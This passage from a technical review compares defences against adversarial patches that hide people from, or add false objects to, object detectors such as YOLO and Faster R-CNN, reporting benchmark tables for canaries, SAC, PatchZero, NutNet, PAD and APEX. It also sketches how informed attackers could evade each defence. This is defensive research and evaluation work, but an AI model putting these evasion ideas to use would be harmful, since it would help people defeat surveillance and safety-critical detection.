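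The false alarm rates on the full set of clean pictures are more informative. The canary raised false alarms on 4.9% of them, the woodpecker on 1.4%, and the two combined on 5.5%. Feng and colleagues show one case where the detector missed a canary against a busy background, and another where a woodpecker made the detector report a person in a strip at the edge of the picture. At a rate of 5.5%, the imaginary camera described earlier would produce about 5,500 false alarms a day.

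The false alarm rate could easily be higher in a busy street, because crowds produce more suppressed boxes and so more canaries that could fail. Only 15.5% of the test pictures had a qualifying box around an object that nobody had attacked, and a clean picture without a qualifying box can't set off the alarm. So the canary seems to have failed in roughly a third of the clean pictures where the defender used it.

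The defence is reasonably fast. With both patches, YOLOv2 averaged 82 to 92 milliseconds per clean picture and 94 to 136 per attacked one, depending on the dataset, or about ten frames per second. The 2023 version reports that the defence roughly doubles the time of an ordinary YOLO run. Clean pictures are faster because many have no qualifying box and need no second run.

Attacks that use several adversarial patches at once are a serious problem for box filling, but this defence caught 149 of 150 attacks with between three and eight patches. The canary only has to be near enough for one patch to disturb it, and it doesn't have to remove any patches.

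### Random patterns against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows which canary the defender will use, and where, can train a patch that hides the person but leaves the canary visible. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the canary and its position at random for each picture. They took the idea from software security, where programs move their data to unpredictable addresses and place secret values in memory to detect tampering.

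Three animals and two positions give six possible canaries, and a patch that evades all of them has to leave every one visible to the detector. A change to the patch that keeps the zebra on the left visible may hide the giraffe on the right. Randomising the animal and position reduces the defence's accuracy only slightly. Across three animals, five positions and three datasets, the canary's F1 on YOLOv8 stayed between 0.935 and 0.992.

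To test this, Feng and colleagues attacked their own defence on YOLOv8. They assumed the attacker has the detector, the defence's code and data, and every canary and woodpecker. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is which canary or woodpecker the defender will draw. For the canary, they trained the adversarial patch to lower both the person's score and the canary's detection loss. For the woodpecker, they trained it to keep the person hidden in pictures that already contained a woodpecker. They also varied the patch's placement and appearance during training to make it more robust.

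| Defence | Attacks that got through, out of 488 | Hours spent making the patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| One giraffe canary, always on the left | 338 | 381 |
| Random choice of three canaries, left or right | 0 | 906 |
| One woodpecker, always on the left | 228 | 333 |
| Woodpecker on a random side | 0 | 434 |

Another 200 attacks, based on the natural-looking patches, also failed against both random versions. The results followed the same pattern in the 2023 version, which used only 40 pictures. There, 23 attacks got past a fixed canary, 8 got past a fixed woodpecker, and none got past the random versions.

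The fixed versions are clearly unsafe. The zeros for the randomized versions are harder to interpret, because Feng and colleagues don't define what counts as beating a defence that changes between runs. An attacker could reuse the 228 patches that beat the woodpecker on the left. They would work whenever the defender chose the left side, giving about 114 successes out of 488 on a single draw. By the same reasoning, the 338 patches that beat the giraffe would succeed about 56 times when the canary is drawn at random from six. The zeros make sense if an attack had to beat every possible choice, which is much harder than what an attacker has to do in practice.

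Whether a one-in-two chance is useful depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a camera randomly picks a new side for every frame and a guard responds to any alarm, a patch that works against only one side has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding an alarm for ten frames. But if the attacker can repeatedly submit pictures to an automatic system without consequences, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes this argument about machine-learning defences in general and recommends avoiding randomness where possible. In their later benchmark, though, Zheng and colleagues found that a random component made one defence harder to attack adaptively.

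Feng and colleagues also argue that the number of combinations is in theory infinite, which would make informed attacks extremely difficult. I doubt the number matters that much, and the same doubt appears in the field's guidance.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a patch or perturbation that works against a moderate number of random choices often works against the rest. It advises testers to beat the defence with the randomness switched off, then switch it back on gradually. Feng and colleagues convincingly beat the defence without randomness, but they didn't report intermediate steps, such as two canaries in one position, which would show whether the attack weakens gradually or their training method fails.

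A breakdown of that kind has misled researchers before. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined BaRT, which defends image classifiers by applying random transformations to the input. BaRT's original evaluation used attacks with approximate gradients, and a stronger attack with exact gradients showed that the results were too optimistic. Similarly, a better method might still succeed against the random canaries, despite the 906 hours Feng and colleagues spent on them.

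### Hiding the suppressed boxes

An attacker could also try to push the scores of the person's boxes below the floor, so that the defender never places a defensive patch. Box filling has the same weakness, and Feng and colleagues measured how hard it is to exploit. On 40 pictures, they trained patches against YOLOv8 to bring the person's class score below 0.05 instead of just below 0.25. Whenever training failed, they made the patch 10% larger and started again.

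The average patch grew from 11,275 to 53,913 pixels, or from 22% of the person's area to 105%. A patch larger than the person would be impractical as a disguise. This is the best evidence so far that suppressed boxes are hard to get rid of, and it supports both box filling and canaries. However, it comes from one detector and one way of training patches. A defender who raises the floor to reduce false alarms also makes the attack easier.

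Like box filling, the defence can miss a pure appearing attack, which needn't leave a suppressed box where the defender could place a canary.

### An alarm or a restored detection

Box filling is meant to return a corrected list of objects. A missing canary only indicates that something in the picture is probably interfering with the detector, though its position gives a rough idea of where to look. A security guard can then look at the live picture, check another camera or send someone to the door. The alarm is useful even when the hidden person can't be recovered as a detection, for example because the patch covers most of their body.

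A self-driving car needs to locate the pedestrian. It could respond to an alarm by slowing down or relying more on its other sensors, but at ten frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% would average about one false alarm every two seconds. In practice, these would come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but that would delay its response to a real attack.

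The woodpecker comes closer to repairing the detection, since the hidden person reappears with their own box. Feng and colleagues use that box only as evidence of an attack. Their F1 scores measure how well attacks are detected, not how often the new box is in the right place, so they can't be compared with AP or recall for restored detections.

A defender could use both methods, checking every picture with a canary and filling boxes only after an alarm. In this test, the slow filling step would then run on only about 5% of the clean pictures, which would prevent most of the false detections that filling creates on them. However, any attack the canary missed would go unrepaired.

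## Training a network to find the patch and blank it out

Box filling works only if the detector draws a low-scoring box of the right size in the right place. A defender can instead train a second network, here called a patch finder, to mark the patch's pixels with a mask. The mask can fit the patch closely, so filling it erases less of the object, and the detector runs only once, on the filled picture. Because the patch finder doesn't rely on low-scoring boxes, it can also find a patch that makes the detector report a stop sign that isn't there. But it needs patches as training examples.

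### How SAC learns to mark patches

*Segment and Complete* (SAC), by Jiang Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), finds patches with a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. (A different Liu, Xin Liu, led the work on DPatch.) The U-Net outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and every pixel above 0.5 goes into the mask.

They first attacked Faster R-CNN to produce 55,000 pictures containing 100 × 100 patches, then trained the patch-finding network on these pictures. They had pasted in the patches themselves, so they knew the correct mask for every picture.

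A finder trained this way recognises patches that fool the detector, but an attacker can also make patches that fool the finder. Liu and colleagues therefore added self-adversarial training. Write P for the finder, M for the true mask and L for the finder's labelling error. For each training picture x, they search for the patch δ* that maximises

L(P(x'), M)

where x' is the picture with the patch pasted in. They then adjust the finder's weights to minimise

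0.3 · L(P(x), empty mask) + 0.7 · L(P(x'), M)

The first term discourages the finder from marking anything in a clean image. The search for δ* takes 200 gradient steps per image, and one pass through the training images takes about eight hours on ten GPUs.

This stage uses neither the detector nor any labels for the objects in the picture, so one finder can work with several detectors. When Liu and colleagues put their finder, without retraining it, in front of another detector, SSD, the clean mAP fell only from 44.5 to 44.4. Under attack with 100 × 100 patches, the mAP was 38.8.

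### Completing a partial mask

The finder may mark only part of a patch, especially if the attacker is trying to fool it. SAC's completion step assumes that the patch is a square and extends the partial mask to cover it.

Let M̂ be the finder's mask and Q any square of s × s pixels in the picture. Let d(M̂, Q) be the number of pixels on which the two disagree, which means the pixels inside Q that the finder left unmarked plus the pixels outside Q that it marked. This count is called the Hamming distance. The rule is to mask every pixel that lies in any square Q for which

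d(M̂, Q) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is the amount of error the defender is willing to tolerate.

The completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the patch is an s × s square and the finder's mask disagrees with it on at most γs² pixels, because the true patch is then one of the squares that pass the test. A defender who doesn't know the patch's size applies the rule to a list of sizes and combines the masks. The guarantee then holds only if the true size is on the list. For COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the list was 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels.

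Suppose the patch is 100 × 100 pixels, and the finder marks 7,000 of its 10,000 pixels plus 500 pixels of background. The finder's mask is then wrong on 3,000 + 500 = 3,500 pixels, or 0.35 of the patch's area. The completed mask is guaranteed to cover the patch if γ is 0.37, but not if γ is 0.1.

A high γ can make the completed mask too large, however. If the finder marks a 100 × 100 patch perfectly, a 125 × 125 square that contains it differs from the mask on 5,625 pixels, or 0.36 of the square's area. At γ = 0.37, every such square passes the test, and the completed mask grows to 150 × 150, more than twice the area of the patch.

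Liu and colleagues therefore start with γ at 0.1 and raise it in steps (0.37, 0.56, 0.69 and so on) until the rule returns a mask. If it never does, they treat the picture as clean. This keeps masks small, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the attacker designs a 100 × 100 patch so that the finder marks only a 75 × 75 square in the middle. That square passes the test at γ = 0.1, so the search stops there. The completed mask is at most 81 pixels wide and high, and more than a third of the patch stays in the picture. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the finder's error on the true patch was 0.44, well above 0.1.

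The guarantee also does not limit how many pixels an attacker can make the finder miss, or ensure that the detector finds the object after the fill, so SAC is not a certified defence.

If the patch isn't square, the guarantee doesn't apply either. For unknown shapes, Liu and colleagues use both the finder's mask and the completed one. They report strong results on circles, rectangles, triangles and other shapes, although the filled area can be larger than the patch. Extra filling can do harm. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested SAC on face recognition and shows that, with an improved finder, the completed squares were more likely to hide eyes and noses, making the person harder to identify.

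### What SAC achieved in 2021

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 COCO pictures with Faster R-CNN. Each attacked picture had one patch in a random place, made specifically for that picture and location, which gives the attacker more power than a single patch for all scenes. These are mAP scores at an IoU of 0.5, with 100 × 100 patches:

| Defence | Clean pictures | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker targets the defence |
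|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing the picture | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Retraining the detector on attacks | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

SAC gained 30.6 points over the undefended detector without reducing performance on clean pictures. JPEG compression and smoothing also did fairly well, but they lost most of their benefit when the attacker took them into account, while SAC lost only one point. The pattern was similar on xView, a collection of overhead images, where patches of the same size cut mAP from 27.2 to 5.3 and SAC brought it back to 23.2, or 22.1 against an attacker who targeted it.

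For printed patches, Liu and colleagues used APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. APRICOT came with only a rough box around each patch, so three annotators drew exact outlines, which Liu and colleagues released as APRICOT-Mask. They trained the patch-finding network on photographs of 54 patches and tested the defence on photographs of the other six.

These patches carry out appearing attacks, which succeed if the detector reports, with a score above 0.30, an object of the attacker's chosen class that overlaps the patch (an IoU of at least 0.10). SAC lowered the success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 of the 138 test photographs to 3. The attacker had made the patches for other detectors, which explains why so few worked even without SAC. The result is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the COCO test.

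Most of SAC's remaining errors come from the fill or from the patch hiding too much of the object. Liu and colleagues report that the finder very rarely misses a patch completely. More often, it removes the patch correctly but the detector mistakes the black square for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. They suggest retraining the detector on pictures with random black squares. This would probably help box filling too, but the defender would have to change the detector.

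### How hard did the attackers try?

To attack SAC adaptively, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the patch affects the final detections. The 0.5 threshold makes this hard to compute because the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere. A pixel whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, for example, stays in the mask.

The usual solution comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the threshold with a smooth function when computing gradients. Liu and colleagues used the simplest replacement, a straight line, which passes the gradient through as if the threshold weren't there. They did the same for the yes-or-no decisions in the completion step.

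Liu and colleagues also tried two refinements of the attack. One also passed gradients through the search for γ, and the other concentrated the gradient on the squares responsible for masking a given pixel. On 200 validation pictures, both usually did worse than the simple attack, so the table above uses the simple one. Many defenders test their defences less thoroughly than this. However, the failure of both refinements shows that SAC is hard to optimise against, and a better attack may still exist. The patches optimised against the full defence had a more structured pattern than those optimised against the finder alone, which Liu and colleagues interpret as attempts to fool the completion step.

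Their test of SAC's components is more revealing. All these figures are for adaptive attacks with 100 × 100 patches:

| Version of SAC | COCO mAP | xView mAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Finder trained on ready-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With completion as well | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, an ordinary patch finder offered almost no protection once the attacker knew about it. Self-adversarial training contributed about three-quarters of the total improvement, so SAC's strength on COCO depends largely on how well that training generalizes to unseen attacks. On xView, completion contributed more than self-adversarial training.

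### PatchZero and attackers who know the defence

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar design without a completion step. It finds the patch with a larger segmentation network (PSPNet) that marks individual pixels, then expands the mask by a few pixels because the network sometimes misses the edges of a patch.

PatchZero fills the mask with the average colour of the training pictures instead of black. Many vision networks subtract this average from every picture before processing it, so the filled pixels become zero, which gives the defence its name. If M is 1 for clean pixels and 0 for pixels the finder marks as a patch, the detector receives

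M·x' + (1 − M)·(average colour)

Xu and colleagues train the finder in two stages. They begin with patches that attack only the detector. When the finder has nearly stopped improving on those, they switch to patches that attack both the finder and the detector, making new patches at every training step as the finder's weights change. Starting with the joint attack would waste effort, because an untrained finder's gradients are nearly random and the finder would learn little from the resulting patches.

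In the joint attack, Xu and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The sigmoid is centred on the threshold and steepest there, so the attack concentrates on pixels that a small change could remove from the mask. The researchers believe this is stronger than the straight line used against SAC, which would mean that SAC's score of 44.0 is too high. They had no access to SAC's code, however, and did not compare the two.

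The PatchZero paper tests the defense with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, using 120 × 120 patches in random places. The AP column shows an average over several overlap requirements, from an IoU of 0.5 upwards, so its scores are lower than those for AP@0.5.

| Pictures and defence | AP | AP@0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean, no defence | 49.2 | 76.4 |
| Clean, PatchZero | 48.4 | 75.3 |
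| Attacked, no defence | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Attacked, filled using the patch's exact location | 43.0 | 68.8 |
| Attacked, PatchZero, attacker ignores the defence | 41.5 | 66.1 |
| Attacked, PatchZero, attacker targets the defence | 35.1 | 60.0 |

The row with the exact location shows the most a perfect finder could achieve with this fill. PatchZero recovers 96% of the possible gain in AP against an attacker who ignores the defense and 78% against one who targets it. The remaining gap of about six points to clean pictures comes from objects that the patches cover.

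In the PASCAL VOC test, Xu and colleagues weakened the attacks by limiting the perturbation strength to 0.3, while Liu and colleagues let the attacker set the pixels to any value. Someone who prints a patch has no reason to accept such a limit. On ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, Xu and colleagues did allow full-strength changes, and there the adaptive attack did much more damage. Accuracy was 75.6% against an attacker unaware of the defense and 55.5% against an informed one, compared with 81.4% for a perfect mask.

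Small gaps in the mask can matter a lot. On a set of aerial photographs, PatchZero's finder marked 99.8% of patch pixels when the attacker ignored it and 98.8% when the attacker targeted it, and classification accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.4% between the two cases. Xu and colleagues think uncovered pixels, especially at the border, explain some of the drop. The result is a reason to be cautious about Mitsubishi Electric's claim that covering part of a patch is enough, because an attacker who knows about the defense can train the patch to work through the pixels left uncovered.

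### Patches unlike those in training

SAC and PatchZero both assume that future patches will resemble the ones in training. Xu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, writing that patches tend to be highly textured and to look different from natural images. This was true of most early patches, and it lets a network find patches that differ somewhat from those it was trained on. On a test with diamond, octagonal and rectangular patches, the undefended detector's mAP fell from 27.33 to zero, while PatchZero, trained only on square patches, kept it at 20.67.

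But attackers can choose patterns that look natural. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures of dogs or cats, then adjusted them to hide people from YOLOv2. On a scale where the detector's own results on clean pictures count as 100, SAC raised mAP from 2.68 to 24.53 against the Thys patch but left it unchanged at 11.62 against the new patch. The paper suggests that SAC failed because its finder had learned from noisy patterns.

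Retraining a patch-finding network on an attack helps it with that attack, but the benefit may not extend much further. Feng and colleagues retrained SAC on Thys patches and on the repeating textures of TC-EGA, then used it to flag attacks. For digital Thys patches on YOLOv8, its F1 was 0.996, higher than that of their own canaries and woodpeckers. Its F1 was 0.828 over all attacks of the kinds used in training, including those on other detectors, and 0.037 over the remaining attacks, of which it caught roughly one in fifty.

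Even a familiar attack method can produce unfamiliar patches. When Feng and colleagues used the Thys method to make a separate patch for each picture, SAC's F1 was only 0.347, and on photographs of printed Thys patches aimed at YOLOv2, it was zero. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and may not have trained SAC as well as its inventors would have, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In SAC's favour, it raised false alarms on only 0.4% of clean pictures, compared with 5.5% for the canary and woodpecker together.

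An attacker can also make the patch faint. Liu and colleagues found that SAC still helped, but became less effective as they reduced how far the patch could differ from the original picture. *IAP* (2025) describes a barely visible patch for image classifiers that succeeded in 100% of attacks against SAC, while the best older attack in its comparison succeeded in 11.6%. Printing and photographing a patch may destroy a faint pattern, so this result matters most for attackers who can alter the digital picture.

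A trained patch finder can also become less accurate when the scene changes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested another one, NAPGuard, on patches made for YOLOv2. NAPGuard's AP@0.5 for locating patches was 99.46 on the INRIA photographs, but between 42.92 and 58.15 on four sets of high-resolution pictures, because it often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. People in those pictures are often small, as are the patches they carry.

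### Attacking the finder and the detector together

A trained finder gives the attacker a second network to fool. Write P(x') for the mask, now with 1 for pixels the finder considers part of a patch, and c for the fill colour. The attacker looks for the patch δ that minimises the object's score s in the filled picture:

s( (1 − P(x'))·x' + P(x')·c )

If the mask covers the whole patch, none of the attacker's colours reach the detector, as when box filling covers the patch. But the finder computes the mask from a picture containing those colours, so the attacker can change δ to shrink the mask and adjust the uncovered pixels so that they still hide the object. Both networks are differentiable, so if the attacker replaces the threshold with a smooth function, gradient descent can optimise δ for both goals at once.

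The attacker may not need to hide the patch. A patch-finding network that takes in a wide area of the picture could respond to a patch by marking a nearby pedestrian as a patch, and the defense would then blank out the pedestrian.

Adversarial training makes such patches harder for an attacker to find, but the finder learns only from the patches that one search produces, with its own objective, smooth replacement for the threshold, number of steps and limits on colour. A different search can find patches that never appeared in training. For example, SAC's self-adversarial training looks for patches that cause as many labelling errors as possible. An attacker might do better with a patch that causes fewer errors in more useful places, such as the neat 75 × 75 square described earlier.

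PatchZero's results show the problem on a small scale. Xu and colleagues trained a separate finder on each of three kinds of attack, then tested every finder on all three, using ImageNet images and attackers who ignored the defence. Against patches made with the Carlini-Wagner method, accuracy was 77.4% with the finder trained on those patches and 67.0% with one trained on a different gradient attack. The Carlini-Wagner patches did the least damage to an undefended classifier, but they were harder to find because they were subtler. A defender who trains only against the most damaging patches may therefore miss weaker ones that still work.

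Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker moves last, but argue that the finder becomes robust after enough rounds of training. The PASCAL VOC results support this for a joint attack like the one used in training, but they are much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who changes methods after the defender has fixed the finder's weights. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC independently and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed it.

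Adding new patches to the training set covers only attacks that someone has already thought of. Other defences use no patch examples and instead search the image for areas with unusual statistics.

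## Filling regions that look statistically unnatural

A defender can measure the statistics of ordinary photographs and fill the areas of an image that deviate from them. This approach assumes that a patch strong enough to fool a detector also looks abnormal.

The simplest sign of abnormality is contrast. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) noticed in *Local Gradients Smoothing* that early patches packed a lot of sharp detail into a small area. They measure how abruptly the image changes at each pixel, then rescale these values across the image to run from 0 to 1, which gives each pixel a score g. In every 15 × 15 block where g averages more than 0.1, they multiply each pixel by 1 − 2.3g, or by zero if that is negative. A pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with a g above 0.43 turns black.

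On an image classifier, patches covering about 4% of the picture cut accuracy from 75.61% to 0.78%, and the smoothing brought it back to 69.37%. But an attacker can evade the smoothing by making the patch smooth, and many already do to some extent, because they use a roughness penalty to make patches printable. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the smoothing on the detector YOLOv5s. It raised mAP from 51.07 to 91.56 against a noisy DPatch square, but lowered it from 28.47 to 18.19 against the smoother Thys patch.

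Naseer and colleagues' own adaptive test doesn't reveal this weakness, because the attack ignored the smoothing step when it computed gradients, so the gradients contained no information about how a smoother patch would help. The attack succeeded on 18% of pictures, compared with 88% without a defence.

### NutNet and badly reconstructed blocks

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces NutNet, which uses an autoencoder as a learned model of ordinary pictures. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds it from that code. If the network can rebuild only ordinary image content, it will rebuild a patch badly, and the error shows where the patch is.

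A network trained only on clean pictures learns to reproduce whatever it receives, including unusual regions. Lin and colleagues paste blocks of random noise into copies of the clean pictures and train the network to output unrelated noise for those copies. This damages its ability to reproduce anything unusual, and the training uses no adversarial patches.

The defender splits a 416 × 416 picture into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels, so that even a small patch fills at least one block. A block is suspicious if its average reconstruction error is above a threshold. Inside suspicious blocks, the defender paints grey only the pixels whose own error is above a second threshold. Lin and colleagues' main results match thresholds of 0.12 for blocks and 0.2 for pixels. Painting whole blocks would erase too much around the patch, while using the pixel test alone would scatter holes across clean areas.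 With YOLOv3 and Thys patches, AP@0.5 was 83.7 with both tests, 76.3 with the block test alone and 68.7 with the pixel test alone.

The best thresholds depend on the attack. Raising them to 0.20 and 0.3 slightly improved YOLOv2's results on clean images and on hiding attacks, because the defence erased less of the scene. But AP for a false "person" created by an appearing attack, which should be near zero, rose from 1.4 to 45.7. A hiding patch seems to fail once much of it is erased, while what remains of an appearing patch can still look like an object.

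When Lin and colleagues masked a random half of the Thys patch, YOLOv2's AP rose from 21.8 to 72.2. Masking 90% raised it only a little further, to 78.3. This supports Mitsubishi Electric's claim that covering part of a patch is enough, at least when the attacker hasn't planned for it. But random masking probably breaks up a pattern more thoroughly than a rectangle that leaves half of it intact.

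They also replaced the patch with a plain grey square of the same size, to measure how much any fill could achieve. For a patch whose height was 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box, AP was 76.2 with NutNet and 79.8 with the grey square. At 0.4 times the diagonal, AP was 34.4 with NutNet and 33.4 with the grey square. On the 80 × 240 pixel person from the box-filling example, this larger patch would be about 101 pixels on each side, wider than the person. NutNet finds these large patches almost perfectly, but too little of the person remains visible for reliable detection.

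NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million for SAC's patch finder, and adds about 8% to the detector's running time. It is one of the few defences of this kind that could process video in real time.

To attack NutNet adaptively, Lin and colleagues trained patches to minimise

(detector's attack loss) + α · (NutNet's reconstruction error)

A large α favours patches that NutNet reconstructs well, and a small α favours patches that hide people. Each cell below gives AP@0.5 without NutNet, then with it:

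| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Thys patch | 31.0 / 78.0 | 20.6 / 83.7 | 41.7 / 82.9 |
| Adaptive, small α | 52.0 / 78.6 | 42.9 / 76.9 | 45.6 / 85.2 |
| Adaptive, large α | 78.0 / 79.6 | 63.0 / 80.5 | 66.0 / 84.9 |

The patches that NutNet reconstructed best barely hid anyone from YOLOv2, even with the defence switched off. Lin and colleagues compared the gradient for hiding the person with the gradient for evading NutNet during training. The two consistently conflicted, so a step that helped to hide the person made the patch easier to find. This is the best direct evidence that an effective patch has to look abnormal.

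This is still limited evidence, because the attack was fairly weak. An attacker only needs a reconstruction error just under the threshold, but this objective keeps lowering the error long after that point. Lin and colleagues also say that the attacker can't optimise through the masking step because it has no useful gradient. But the attack on SAC got around the same obstacle by using a smooth substitute for the threshold, which would be natural to try here.

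### Mutual information and recompression

PAD needs no training of its own. It looks for areas that seem unrelated to their surroundings, using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For two neighbouring windows A and B, with pixels paired by position, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is the share of pairs with value a in one window and b in the other, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares of each value in its own window.

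Two four-pixel windows of dark (D) and light (L) pixels have 1 bit of mutual information if both are D D L L, because knowing a pixel in one window is enough to determine the pixel at the same position in the other. If the windows are D D L L and D L D L, all four pairings are equally common, so knowing a pixel doesn't help predict its partner, and the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if both windows are completely dark, because there is no uncertainty to remove, so two windows of clear sky get the same score as two unrelated textures.

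Jing and colleagues slide a window across the image and average its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right of it. They argue that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, which would make this average low. But their published formulas mark high values as suspicious and discard low ones.

The way a computer estimates mutual information may explain why this works anyway. Suppose the four pixels in one window have brightness values of 10, 80, 150 and 220, and those in the next have 33, 201, 97 and 140, all chosen at random. Each value and each pair of values occurs only once, so the formula gives 2 bits, the maximum for four pixels, even though the windows are unrelated. Real windows are larger, but there are 65,536 possible pairs of brightness values, so most pairs will still be rare. The estimate then mainly reflects how varied the pixels are, so a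 busy patch scores high, as gravel does. If this is right, the measure works more like a texture detector than its theory suggests.

PAD's other signal comes from JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Saving a JPEG again at the same quality changes it little. If the picture contains a patch pasted in from another source, the patch and the rest of the picture will usually change by different amounts when resaved. PAD resaves the picture at several quality settings and records how much each area changes.

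PAD rescales both maps, averages them, keeps the 20% of pixels with the highest values, and removes isolated specks. The remaining blobs have ragged outlines, so PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that divides an image into regions without classifying them. If the blobs cover more than half of a region, PAD fills the whole region with black.

On the INRIA photographs with YOLOv5s, PAD raised mAP under a Thys patch from 28.47 to 84.01 and left results on clean pictures almost unchanged. But these attacks were digital, which suits the compression signal, because a camera records a printed patch together with the scene and both go through the same lens and compression. The signal mattered a great deal in the digital tests. On YOLOv8 with a Thys patch, recompression alone gave an mAP of 86.3, mutual information alone gave 78.6, and the two together gave 87.5.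 Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the compression signal may weaken when a printed patch is photographed, which may be one reason why PAD did worse on printed patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

The main paper includes no attack designed against PAD. An attacker who can edit the digital file might weaken the compression signal by saving the finished picture several times.

### APEX searches inside low-scoring boxes

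*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium 2026) combines this kind of search with the low-scoring boxes that box filling uses. Its defence, APEX, searches each box and fills only the patch it finds there, so even a box around a person's whole body is useful.

The boxes address a problem that Wang and colleagues call signal dilution. A defence that analyses the whole picture has to distinguish the patch from everything else in it, including foliage, brickwork and crowds. In a 2,000 × 1,500 pixel photograph, a 40 × 40 patch takes up about 0.05% of the area. Marking the hottest 15% of pixels as suspicious selects 450,000 pixels, and a large tree with a stronger texture than the patch could account for all of them. In a 150 × 200 crop around the person, the same patch takes up more than 5% of the area and competes only with the rest of the crop. Marking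 15% now selects 4,500 pixels, enough to cover the whole patch and some of its surroundings.

APEX works as follows:

1. Run the detector with a threshold of 0.1 and keep the boxes for the protected class, such as people. Merge overlapping boxes, drop those smaller than 16 × 16 pixels, and cut out the rest as crops.
2. Blur each crop slightly and compute the mutual information between neighbouring areas. Give areas with varied pixels up to 50% more weight. Blurring weakens natural fine texture, while the blocks of colour in a patch tend to survive.
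3. Make a separate edge map at full, half and quarter resolution, marking places where the strength or direction of an edge changes abruptly. This helps with patches whose colours match the background.
4. Average the two maps, keep the hottest 15% of the pixels and remove small islands.
5. Divide the crop into regions with SAM, and treat a region as a patch if the hot pixels cover more than 70% of it.
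6. Enlarge the mask slightly and repaint the area with LaMa, a network that fills holes in pictures from their surroundings.

In step 5, a 3,000-pixel region with 2,400 hot pixels is 80% covered, so APEX repaints it. If SAM returned the torso and the patch as one region of 10,000 pixels, the same hot pixels would cover 24% of it, and the patch would stay. Step 4 keeps 15% of every crop as hot pixels, whether or not the crop contains a patch, so APEX also relies on step 5 to leave clean pictures unchanged. This works only if the hot pixels in a clean crop are too scattered to fill a region.

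Wang and colleagues tested APEX with five detectors and eight attacks on INRIA, COCO and a set of thermal images, always with people as the protected class. The table shows mAP for YOLOv3, and the share of patches for which the predicted mask had an IoU above 0.5 with the real one:

| Patch | No defence | APEX | Patches located |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thys | 38.51 | 90.23 | 82.42% |
| Repeating texture (TC-EGA) | 41.37 | 86.62 | 74.55% |
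| Natural-looking, from *Diffusion to Confusion* | 23.29 | 81.27 | 67.84% |
| Flower-shaped | 15.67 | 76.84 | 62.33% |
| QR-code pattern in thermal images | 18.43 | 61.52 | 66.38% |

APEX beat PAD by 2 points on the Thys patch but by nearly 17 on the flower-shaped one. Wang and colleagues don't report detection scores for images without patches.

Switching off APEX's box search and analysing the whole picture lowered mAP for Faster R-CNN under the Thys patch from 88.46 to 82.59. Removing the mutual-information map instead lowered it to 71.36, so dilution is a real problem but not the main one. Without the edge map, APEX located more patches (93.72% instead of 82.42%), but the rate of false masks rose from 5.63% to 23.97%. The edge map seems to help mainly by ruling out areas that contain no patch.

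APEX also depends on its boxes, so it misses a patch that lies outside the crops, such as one in the corner of the picture, or one that pushes the score of every nearby box below 0.1. At that threshold, YOLOv3 found 96.84% of the people in INRIA but only 80.88% in COCO, where a threshold of 0.025 would have found 93.59%. Wang and colleagues chose the higher value to save time. Feng and colleagues found it very hard to push YOLOv8's scores below 0.05, but pushing them below 0.1 should be easier.

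The adaptive tests are less convincing than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues trained patches against YOLOv2 with two extra penalties, separately and together. One penalises the number of boxes above a confidence threshold, to leave APEX with nowhere to search. The other penalises differences between the patch and its surroundings in average colour and spread of colours. Their plots show that APEX restored detection almost as well against these patches as against ordinary ones.

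But neither penalty is a strong attack on the defence. A count of boxes has no useful gradient, and the paper describes no smooth substitute. Two areas can also have the same average and spread but look completely different. The paper states in one passage that an attack also targeted the edge map, but the formulas in the appendix contain no term for it.

Wang and colleagues point out that adaptive patches take longer to make than ordinary ones. The slowest attack took about seven hours (500 rounds at 50 seconds each), compared with two and a half hours for an ordinary patch, a difference too small to deter a determined attacker.

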